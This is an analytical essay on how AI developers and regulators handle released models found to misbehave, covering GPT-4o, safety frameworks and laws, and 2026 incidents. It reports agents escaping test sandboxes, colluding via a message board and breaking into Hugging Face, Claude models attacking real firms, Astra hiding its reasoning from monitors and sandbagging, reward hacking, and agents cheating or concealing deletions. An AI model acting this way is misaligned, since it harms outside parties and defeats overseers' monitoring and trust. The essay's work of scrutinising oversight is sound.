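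On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The company presented GPT-5 as a better replacement and did not claim that GPT-4o was unsafe. Users protested, some because they had built their work around GPT-4o and others because they had become attached to its warm manner. Within about a day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to bring it back for paying customers. He later said that suddenly removing models people depended on was a mistake.

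OpenAI restored GPT-4o knowing that it was at least twice as prone to flattery as its replacement, GPT-5, and the people who wanted it back may have liked it partly for that reason. On prompts designed to invite flattery, GPT-4o gave sycophantic answers 14.5% of the time, compared with less than 6% for GPT-5. This wasn't an adverse finding, because nobody with authority had judged 14.5% too high.

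Later that month, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, had encouraged him. OpenAI denies responsibility, and other families have since brought similar claims. Raine died two weeks before the faulty update came out, so if his parents are right, GPT-4o itself was dangerous and the April rollback could not have fixed that.

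Restoring GPT-4o was still reasonable for some users, such as those who wrote fiction with it, and losing it suddenly could itself have hurt people who relied on it for emotional support. OpenAI would have done better to restore it with an end date and stronger safeguards for users in distress. It promised only to give notice before any future removal.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It cited low demand, with only 0.1% of users still choosing the model each day. That figure understates the model's popularity, because most users did not pay and so could not choose it. If one user in twenty paid, about 2% of those who could choose GPT-4o did so each day. Users protested again, but this time OpenAI went ahead. By then its newer models had settings that let people choose a warmer manner, so users lost less of what they had valued in GPT-4o.

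### Who sees the benefit and who bears the harm

The people who use these products see the benefit every day. A detective gets a name to investigate, a military planner gets a tool whose supplier permits any lawful use, and someone having a bad evening gets a kind reply. The harm is less visible to them, for different reasons in each case.

| Product | Who bears the harm | Would the user notice? | What users lose if the product changes or goes |
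|---|---|---|---|
| Police facial recognition | People who resemble a suspect | Only if the lead proves false | Three-quarters of the searches that gave a lead |
| Grok in classified systems | Potentially, anyone affected by a leak or by manipulated analysis | Probably not, if the manipulation works | A supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms |
| GPT-4o's April update | Users and people close to them | Often, because the flattery was obvious | Very little |
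| GPT-4o as a whole | Probably a small share of users, and people close to them | Seldom | A familiar manner and established habits |

Complaints are more likely to reveal a lost benefit than a harm. Police forces noticed within a month that they had fewer leads, and they could complain to a national body. Someone the police wrongly question may never learn that they were identified by software. GPT-4o's admirers reached Altman within a day, while someone the model had misled might not realise it. An organisation that adjusts a product in response to complaints will therefore tend to restore the benefit and leave the harm, even if everyone acts in good faith.

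The police case also shows that an easy fix is not always enough. Police promptly raised the threshold by changing a setting, but the change lasted only a month because they lost leads. OpenAI's April rollback lasted because users could see the fault and lost little when it was removed. When a fix takes away something users value, someone who doesn't use the product probably needs to protect the fix.

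Britain's planned watchdog might provide that protection, since it could ask a court to bar a police force from using the technology if the force breaks the rules. To do this well, the watchdog would need to know how many people the software wrongly picks out. When the Home Office announced the watchdog, the evidence it gave for facial recognition was mostly about benefits, including 173 arrests during a trial of live cameras in Croydon.

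## What AI developers have promised to do about a flagged model

A customer can stop using an AI model, but usually only its developer can repair it or withdraw it from everyone. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that had published safety frameworks that explain how they test for the most serious dangers and what they will do about the results. Most of the detailed rules in the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind frameworks apply to models awaiting release, and the promises about models already in use are much looser.

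### Planning to correct a released model

In September 2023, the month Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, O'Brien and colleagues argued that tests before release would miss some dangers. Users find ways to get more out of a model, for instance by connecting it to other software, and a deceptive model might behave well until the tests were over. They proposed five kinds of correction. Four restrict who can use the model, how often, for what purposes and with which features. The fifth is to shut it down. The restrictions leave most customers with a working service, so a developer can use them on weaker evidence than it would want for a shutdown.

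They also advised developers to prepare before anything went wrong. A company should decide what evidence would trigger a correction and who could order one. It should state in its contracts that it may restrict the model, and work out what customers would use instead. The Pentagon's difficulty in replacing Claude shows how much it matters to plan for a substitute.

Developers have since adopted much of this to deal with misuse. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists measures such as suspending accounts, verifying users and blocking newly discovered "jailbreaks", prompts that get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons, with exemptions for trusted users. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes a response plan for safety incidents, with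 teams that contain the problem and look for its cause.

There is less public evidence that the companies have prepared for a shutdown. None of the three companies' frameworks names a test result that would lead the company to withdraw a released model, or explains what customers would use in the meantime. OpenAI also said in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that it was giving less priority to safety drills and would instead attack its own safeguards continuously. Such attacks can show whether a safeguard holds, but they are less useful for finding out whether staff could take a popular model offline outside working hours.

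### Which findings count

Suppose a developer discovers that a model it has been selling for two months sometimes switches off its monitoring software and then denies having done so. Whether the developer has promised to act in this case depends mostly on how capable the model is.

OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. For each area it defines a "High" level, at which a model would significantly increase an existing danger, and a "Critical" level, at which it would create a new kind of danger. Disabling a monitor falls under none of the three areas. OpenAI does list "undermining safeguards" as a subject it is researching, and says that if a model has reached High in a tracked area, its safeguards must work even if the model tends to undermine them. If the model is below High in all three areas, discovering that it disables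 monitors triggers nothing under this framework.

A model reaches Google DeepMind's threshold for "stealth and situational awareness" when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out the model seriously undermining human control. Google DeepMind then periodically assesses the risk, including the risk from use inside Google, and may consider how the model tends to behave. If a model is below every threshold, the company deems its risk acceptable for the purposes of the framework, however badly the model behaves. In practice Google also looks at behaviour directly, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) includes an assessment of cheating and overreach.

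Anthropic comes closest to treating misbehaviour as a danger in its own right. One of its thresholds covers misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, where an AI that people rely on heavily could commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Even this threshold applies only to models capable of great damage.

Starting from capability is reasonable because a model that can do little harm may be safe to use even if it behaves badly. But this approach depends on accurate capability tests, and a model that deceives its developer may also underperform on them deliberately. OpenAI recognises this problem and says that in that case it would assume a cautious upper limit on what the model can do.

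All three frameworks also leave out much ordinary harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. As far as anyone knows, GPT-4o's flattery caused nothing close to that, so OpenAI had to deal with it under other policies.

### Who decides, and what must follow

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompts a review of a model in use | A regular report every three to six months; sooner for some internal models | Evidence that safeguards are failing, or a significant change in the model or its use | Monitoring and incidents, or a large gain in capability |
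| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, with advice from a safety group; the board can reverse the decision | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Promised response | Explain whether the benefits justify the risks | Check the evidence and review the safeguards | "May" update the risk assessment and the safeguards |
| Duty to suspend or withdraw a released model | None stated | None stated | None stated |
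| Can competitors' conduct change the answer? | Yes | Yes, under conditions | Yes, for misuse |
| Do alignment findings count? | Yes, if they bear on catastrophic sabotage | Mainly when the model has reached High in a tracked area | Yes, once the model reaches the stealth threshold |

The empty row covers only what the three companies have bound themselves to do, and all of them can still withdraw a model whenever they like. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks it should. OpenAI has a firmer rule about development, promising to halt work on a model that reaches Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards. In August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that level for Astra, then an upcoming model.

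Anthropic relies mainly on its Risk Reports, which cover every model it has released and the riskier ones it uses internally. Its policy requires it to publish sooner, within 30 days, if it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of misalignment than any it has publicly analysed. The policy has no matching rule for when Anthropic discovers a serious problem in a model the public already uses. A report can also leave out anything from the 30 days before publication, and the next may come six months later. If Anthropic made the discovery just after one report's cut-off date, it could wait about seven months before this policy required it to publish. It might well act or publish sooner, and the law may require it to tell a regulator.

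Anthropic used to promise more. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) committed it to replacing a deployed model with a less capable one if the model turned out to need stronger safeguards and the company could not provide even interim ones. This rule applied to dangerous capabilities, so it might not have covered a model that merely lied. Still, it gave staff a course of action when every milder response had failed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that Anthropic had also committed from the start to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026.

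Anthropic explains the change as a collective action problem. It argues that if one careful company stops while others continue, the least careful will set the pace, and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. This is a serious argument against a long pause in development, but a weaker reason to drop the promise about released models, because a company can replace one model with an earlier version for a few weeks and keep developing the next. It would lose some revenue, and perhaps some customers, but would probably stay at the frontier.

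At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, which it tries to keep "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible". The chief executive can decide without the group and appoints its members, either personally or through a delegate. Under a fast-track process for emergencies, the group's chair works with management on an immediate response. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that its safeguards work. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of that company's rules, likewise finds that the governance section is thin and that the rules rely heavily on internal judgement.

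Some flexibility is useful, since a filter may solve a problem that would require a shutdown under a rigid rule. But developers can keep that flexibility and still commit to a deadline. A federal agency can choose any repair that works for a flaw on CISA's list, but it must disconnect the machine if it cannot repair the flaw in time. None of the three developers has made a comparable promise about its models.

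### When a competitor takes the same risk

All three companies allow for competitors being less careful. OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and weaker safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can already do when it judges the danger of misuse.

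Some of Anthropic's promises depend on its competitors. If it is clearly ahead with a model able to automate AI research, it will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all competitors with such models can make that argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match them. It concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. When comparisons with competitors play a major part in a decision to go ahead, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must approve the Risk Report.

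The reasoning behind these clauses works much better for misuse than for misalignment. Suppose five companies sell models that could each help a terrorist equally well. Withdrawing one achieves almost nothing, because the terrorist can use another. If instead each model has an independent 1% chance per year of causing a disaster through its own misbehaviour, the yearly chance of at least one disaster is 4.9%, and withdrawing one model lowers it to 3.9% even if the other four stay on sale.

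Google DeepMind's rules partly reflect this difference. They list other companies' models as a factor in judging safeguards against misuse, but not among the factors for misalignment. Anthropic's clauses separate misuse from misalignment less clearly.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Even a fairly specific rule can be hard to apply once a product is on the market. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first it treated as High in cybersecurity. Within days, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained that the release lacked the misalignment safeguards that OpenAI's own framework called for. The group argued that this also broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish.

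According to Fortune, OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said it had intended to require the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cyber capability with "long-range autonomy", the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. Its indirect tests had not shown that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability, and the company said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

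The Midas Project's reading is more natural. In its list of safeguards for a model with High cyber capability, OpenAI requires protection against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment", without any condition about autonomy. OpenAI's reading relies on the nearby description of the risk, where the company explains that a model with both cyber capability and autonomy might bypass its monitoring and so weaken its control over every other danger. That explains why the safeguards matter, but it doesn't clearly limit when they apply.

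The two readings are closer in practice than they look. OpenAI's framework lets it meet the misalignment requirement by showing that a model cannot act autonomously, so the same tests might have satisfied the rule. The readings differ on the burden of proof: the Midas Project's required OpenAI to show that the model lacked this ability, while OpenAI's required only that nobody had shown the model to have it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and its inspector general had a similar disagreement about Davis-Besse.

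The written rule still mattered because outsiders could compare it with what OpenAI had done. But they could not keep the model off the market while someone decided whether the company had complied. OpenAI had written the rule, interpreted it and acted on its interpretation before the complaint arrived.

Legal enforcement may also encourage vaguer promises. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the new laws, while keeping the Preparedness Framework for practices that go further. The newer document, which OpenAI names as its framework under California's SB 53, has no equivalent of the disputed rule. In it, OpenAI promises "appropriate" measures to reduce risks to acceptable levels, and it would be much harder to accuse a company of breaking that promise. Anthropic also has a separate document for SB 53.

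### Duties to report and powers to stop

If developers are required to report a dangerous model, the authorities will learn about it, but they can't act over a developer's objections unless they also have the power to stop its use.

| Rule | What developers must tell others | Who can stop a released model? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Their framework, their risk assessments and critical safety incidents | Nobody gains this power; the state can seek fines |
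| EU AI Act | Serious incidents and, on request, technical information | The European Commission can restrict market access |
| EU code of practice | Their risk assessments, with updates | Companies that sign promise to do so themselves if necessary |
| White House Accord | Information for outside auditors | Nobody, on the terms reported so far |

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency services office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger, developers must instead alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. They must also send the office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million.

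When a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, California's law can count this as a critical incident if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. But the law excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to bring it out. The model that switches off its monitor might therefore be reportable if it did so during a customer's project, but not if it did so in such an evaluation. The exclusion spares developers from reporting every successful test and avoids discouraging them from testing. It also means that California may learn of the problem only after it has occurred in real use.

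The legal definitions cover much smaller disasters than the voluntary definitions do. OpenAI's governance framework covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from one incident. It also covers loss of control, such as a model evading its developer's oversight, though OpenAI calls most of its levels for this danger "exploratory".

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies made with President Trump on 29 September 2026, adds outside scrutiny. Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors a month before it is clear exactly what the auditors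 should check. An auditor could reveal that a company had ignored its own rules, but the company would still decide what to do about the model.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*, August 2026). It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $50 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

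The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, comes closest to a promise to withdraw a flagged model. Signatories agree to restrict, withdraw or recall a model "as necessary" if its risks are not acceptable. The company makes that judgement first, but the European Commission can examine it.

OpenAI's public framework states the code's commitments in milder terms. If the company has reasonable grounds to think that its case for a model's safety no longer holds, it will reassess the risks and update its report to the regulator as appropriate. The framework does not mention recall. Every six months, OpenAI will also consider whether to update the reports on its most capable models, but it can skip the update if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. This saves work when the new model replaces the old one, but customers often keep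 using the old one, and a fault in it would matter just as much to them.

The Commission has the most power over models that companies sell in Europe. It has less power over a model that an American developer uses only for its own research, because it cannot withdraw a model that was never on the European market.

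## What AI developers did when models misbehaved in 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each disclosed that at least one of its models had got into another organisation's computers during testing. OpenAI had also seen a model misbehave while its staff were using it for work. The companies' responses are the best evidence so far of how developers treat a flagged model, though most of it comes from their own accounts.

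### A model that OpenAI paused and brought back

In May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and was giving staff limited, monitored access to it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what went wrong.

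In one case, OpenAI told the model to post an experiment's results only on Slack, a messaging service. The model instead followed the instructions of the public project it was working on, which asked for submissions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and it left its closed working environment to submit there. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries credited it. In another case, the model looked for other systems' private answers to a problem and told the user that it was working around a security check.

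OpenAI paused access to the model. The company's existing tests had missed this behaviour, probably because earlier models usually stopped when something blocked them. OpenAI wrote new tests based on the failures and trained the model to retain its instructions during long tasks. It also added a monitor that tracks the whole task and can pause it until the user has looked at what the model is doing.

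OpenAI then put the model back into a small set of the situations where it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. In one missed case, the model was trying to clear some stuck programs and issued a command that would have shut down every program it had permission to stop on that machine. The command timed out and did nothing. The low rating makes more sense if severity means the harm an action caused than if it means the harm the action risked.

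OpenAI restored limited access and reported on 20 July that it had seen no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. It did not give the number of tasks or the length of the pause, so outsiders cannot tell how strong this evidence is. Still, OpenAI handled this case well. It stopped using the model, worked out what its tests had missed, and checked the fix against real failures before giving staff access again. Stopping also caused little disruption, because no customer used the model and staff presumably had others to work with.

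### Missed warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

On the day OpenAI published that account, its security staff found evidence that other internal models had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Many separate agents had been taking a hacking test. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards to see what the models could do, and it intended the agents to work separately and without internet access. Instead, they left messages for one another, reached the internet and looked for the test answers. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale, also took part.

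The sequence below comes from OpenAI's technical report on the incident and its shorter companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | What OpenAI's staff knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | Training and testing went on |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to the hacking test | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
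| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service | Took the service offline, cancelled the agents' login details and rebuilt it |
| 7 July | They had closed the known route | Resumed hacking tests |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced a break-in | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| 19 July | A second security alert pointed to the test | Began an investigation |
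| 20 July | Evidence linked the test to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked the test |
| 21 July | OpenAI's models were responsible | Told the public |

The agents got back on the internet about a day after the tests resumed, and they broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. Much of this effort was pointless. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their message board. Most agents already had the answer they needed but wrongly believed that OpenAI's marking would require more.

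Nobody with authority had made a judgement about the late-May observation, so it was not an adverse finding. By 5 July OpenAI had a formal finding, but its responders treated it as a software fault, which they repaired and reported to the software's maker. The repair could not change the models' readiness to look for a way out, and the models soon found another flaw. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not realise that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered, although another team had seen them do so six weeks earlier. The Shuttle's senior reviewers had similarly missed the warning about cold weather.

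The advice of 27 June is harder to judge. An alert about hacking is not very surprising during a hacking test, and the responders may have assumed that the test environment would contain it. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a critical review, says that OpenAI's report includes essentially none of its employees' reasoning, so outsiders cannot know whether the staff considered stopping and rejected it or never saw it as their decision. OpenAI seems slightly unsure how much to concede. It writes in the technical report that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the companion post, published the same day, that they "should have".

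OpenAI has since introduced a rule that expects staff to pause an activity when the company's monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on the people who want to continue, whereas at Davis-Besse and before the Challenger launch, the people who wanted to stop had to prove the danger.

This rule is sensible for internal tests, even if most alerts turn out to be false. Suppose that pausing a test for a day costs $50,000, a break-in costs $10 million, and only one alert in 100 is real. Pausing for all 100 alerts would cost $5 million, half as much as the break-in. But tired staff may learn to declare alerts false. OpenAI plans to let its systems shut down severe cases automatically, which would help if the monitors are accurate enough.

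### What OpenAI stopped

OpenAI (2026) reported in an update to its public disclosure that, after the discovery, it deactivated and encrypted the research model and restricted access to it. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down every job using that family of models, but they later found another copy in light use and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI took nine days to find every copy, although it controlled all of them.

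OpenAI also slowed the training of other models. On 18 August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training that rewards a model for completing tasks, and OpenAI believes this stage had rewarded some of the behaviour behind the break-in. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

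The pause was real but limited. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* describes it as "narrower than the word implies", and Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, less than six weeks after the discovery. Some of the burden will outlast the pause, because the company now requires monitoring whenever it trains or tests, with tools, a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. It estimates that the monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored.

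### Why GPT-5.6 Sol stayed on sale

None of the measures OpenAI announced in July and August withdrew GPT-5.6 Sol or restricted its customers. The company reported the incident had not affected customer data or the functions and availability of its products.

Sol played a smaller part than the research model, but one Sol agent ran code on a Hugging Face server, another copied part of a private dataset into a public one, and others used the message board. OpenAI had therefore found through its own investigation that a model it was selling would, under some conditions, join an attack on another company.

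OpenAI's defence is that customers do not use Sol under those conditions. It has published three kinds of evidence:

- Its filters for customers would have flagged the agents' work on the hacking test as unsafe.
- The models' tendency to attack surrounding systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the software and standing instructions that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.
- "Auto-review", in which a second model checks risky actions before they happen, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the sessions OpenAI examined.

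This is a good argument for keeping Sol on sale, because the behaviour came from a combination of model, task and missing safeguards that few customers would reproduce. The evidence has gaps, however. OpenAI describes some of the results as preliminary, and it developed the test behind the hundredfold figure after the incident, when it had already kept Sol on sale. OpenAI recommends auto-review in its coding product, but some customers may not use it. A business that builds its own software around the model may also give it quite different standing instructions.

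A hundredfold reduction can still leave a noticeable risk if the starting rate is high. In a later test built from the hardest hacking tasks, Sol without its production safeguards went after forbidden targets 56% of the time. If the same reduction applied there, the rate would be about 1 in 180. Ordinary work should produce far fewer attempts per task, but customers give the model far more tasks than any tester does.

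Withdrawing Sol would have been excessive. Better interim measures would have been to turn on auto-review by default for long unsupervised tasks and to warn customers who use Sol without OpenAI's software. These measures would have caused OpenAI some inconvenience and used more computing power, but they would have lost it few sales.

### The Astra delay

On 7 August, while it was still investigating the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The finding concerned Astra's abilities rather than any misbehaviour, and OpenAI stressed that Astra had played no part in the break-in.

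OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It also told the White House it would delay the release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing the release of one of its own models because of cyber concerns.

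OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Experts had seen the model find unknown flaws in well-protected software and turn them into working attacks. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, followed on 17 November, according to Riley's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6.2 Astra for professional work* (2026).

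Several things changed during those 27 days, or at least before the release:

| Concern | What OpenAI reported before release |
|---|---|
| Criminals using the model | Astra refused 91.5% of disguised requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol |
| Access to its strongest hacking abilities | A small group of testers at first, then approved defenders |
| The model exceeding its instructions | No attempts on forbidden targets in the test where Sol made them 56% of the time |
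| Misbehaviour during customers' work | Automatic monitoring that can stop a task |
| Use inside OpenAI | A set of alignment tests that Astra-class models must pass first |

Some of this work had begun long before August, so the delay did not produce all of it. The improvement also looks smaller on realistic work. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. That is a useful gain, but much smaller than the drop from 56% to zero on a test modelled on the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI had strong reason to train against a repeat of that incident, and its success on that test may not carry over fully to other situations.

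In the same overview, OpenAI disclosed an alignment problem with Astra. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they act, and OpenAI's monitors read that reasoning for signs of trouble. Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told Astra to do badly on a test on purpose, the monitors did not notice. Astra could also sometimes carry out sabotage undetected when told to.

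OpenAI released Astra anyway. It argues that the model evaded monitoring mainly when testers pushed it to, and that Astra respects restrictions better than Sol. It also treats monitoring as a second layer of protection behind the model's own good behaviour, which is reasonable as long as the evidence of good behaviour is independent of the monitors. But if the flags in the coding simulation depended on the model's written reasoning, part of the apparent improvement could be better concealment. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning, and in the test based on Hugging Face it could count attempts on forbidden targets directly.

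OpenAI had a written rule that covered Astra's cyber abilities, but no such rule covered the signals before the Hugging Face break-in. In its framework, OpenAI had promised to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards, so the August finding called for a response before anyone had been harmed. The rule may not fully explain OpenAI's caution, since the company had just been publicly embarrassed and its managers would probably have been cautious without the rule. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) cites a source who believed the break-in had started a wider change in thinking at AI companies.

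### Anthropic's review of its own tests

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to look for similar cases. On 23 July it began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which one of its Claude models might have reached the internet, and it stopped all its hacking tests the same day. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published a week later, describes three incidents involving six of those runs. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations before it published, and neither had noticed anything.

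Claude had internet access in these cases because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests, so it did not have to break out of a closed environment. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no access, so it mistook real companies for part of the exercise. The models differed in what they did as evidence built up that the companies were real.

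| Model | Harm | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Took login details and reached a database at a real company | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that 15 real systems ran | Considered the possibility, then convinced itself that it was in a simulation |
| An internal test model | Broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

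The newest model behaved best. Anthropic finds this encouraging but warns against concluding much from three isolated cases. The cases also involved different tasks, so the order could easily be due to chance.

Anthropic did not announce that it would withdraw or restrict any of these models. Like OpenAI, it argued that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked the behaviour. That is a fair defence of most customers' use, but it does not cover Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the company's partners use Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards, and that the company was still preparing safe practices for them on 31 August.

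By then Anthropic had further evidence about Mythos 5. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that models had taken unauthorised actions during tests in which it had deliberately allowed internet access. Axios reported 19 such actions, including attempts to create fake identities online and to insert malicious code into a public software project. Mythos 5 took most of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

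Partners may have good reason to keep using Mythos 5, because people who defend computer systems need a model that will search for weaknesses. But the safeguards were missing, so Anthropic could not rely on them to make that use safe. Until the new practices were ready, it could have required partners to keep the model off the internet or have a person approve each of the model's online actions. It may have done so privately.

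Anthropic's diagnosis also changed. On 30 July it called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure" (the harness is the software around the model). A month later it blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems: the models had explained away evidence that conflicted with what they had been told, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The change matters because better test environments will fix an operational failure but won't make a model less reckless.

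Anthropic paused its own hacking tests only briefly, but kept those run by outside firms on hold until it had agreed stricter rules with them. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks, and most of that training had resumed by the end of August. This training pause received less attention than OpenAI's. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic said its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Twelve days later, Anthropic disclosed its own training pause.

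In August, Anthropic discovered a case that its first review, in July, had missed. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had got into outside systems in January. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the full search covered about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as the July review.

In a similar case, Meta disclosed in August that a model in development had hacked an outside system after an independent testing company misconfigured the model's internet access, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026). Outside testers are supposed to check developers' work independently, but in these cases their equipment exposed other people to the models.

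### Stopping a model during training

Developers can also act before anyone relies on a model. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was learning to please its graders instead of doing its tasks properly. It was writing notes to "the reviewer" even when nobody had mentioned one. Anthropic discarded three days of training, changed the tasks that had taught the model to do this, and resumed training from an earlier copy.

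In April Anthropic went further and froze changes to its training tasks for about a month, because it was creating tasks faster than it could check them. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use for faults such as being impossible or rewarding cheating, and put them back only after repairing them. Even so, it later found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty tasks in use. OpenAI's 30-minute rule could also fail if reviewers dismiss correct warnings.

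### Cheating by models on sale

The incidents so far mostly involved unusual tests with safeguards switched off. Gray Swan's tracker, launched on 1 December, tests agents on something closer to ordinary work. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios across 11 simulated workplaces. The company repeats each version five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, defeats the purpose of the task or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, one agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

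| Model | Developer | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Most of these figures come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the results; the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan's own page. Small differences near the top mean little, because a model that cheated in one of five runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24 scenarios would average 0.8%. But chance can't plausibly explain the gap between 0.8% and 62.8%. The two Google models also differ greatly, so a developer's name doesn't reliably predict how a particular model behaves.

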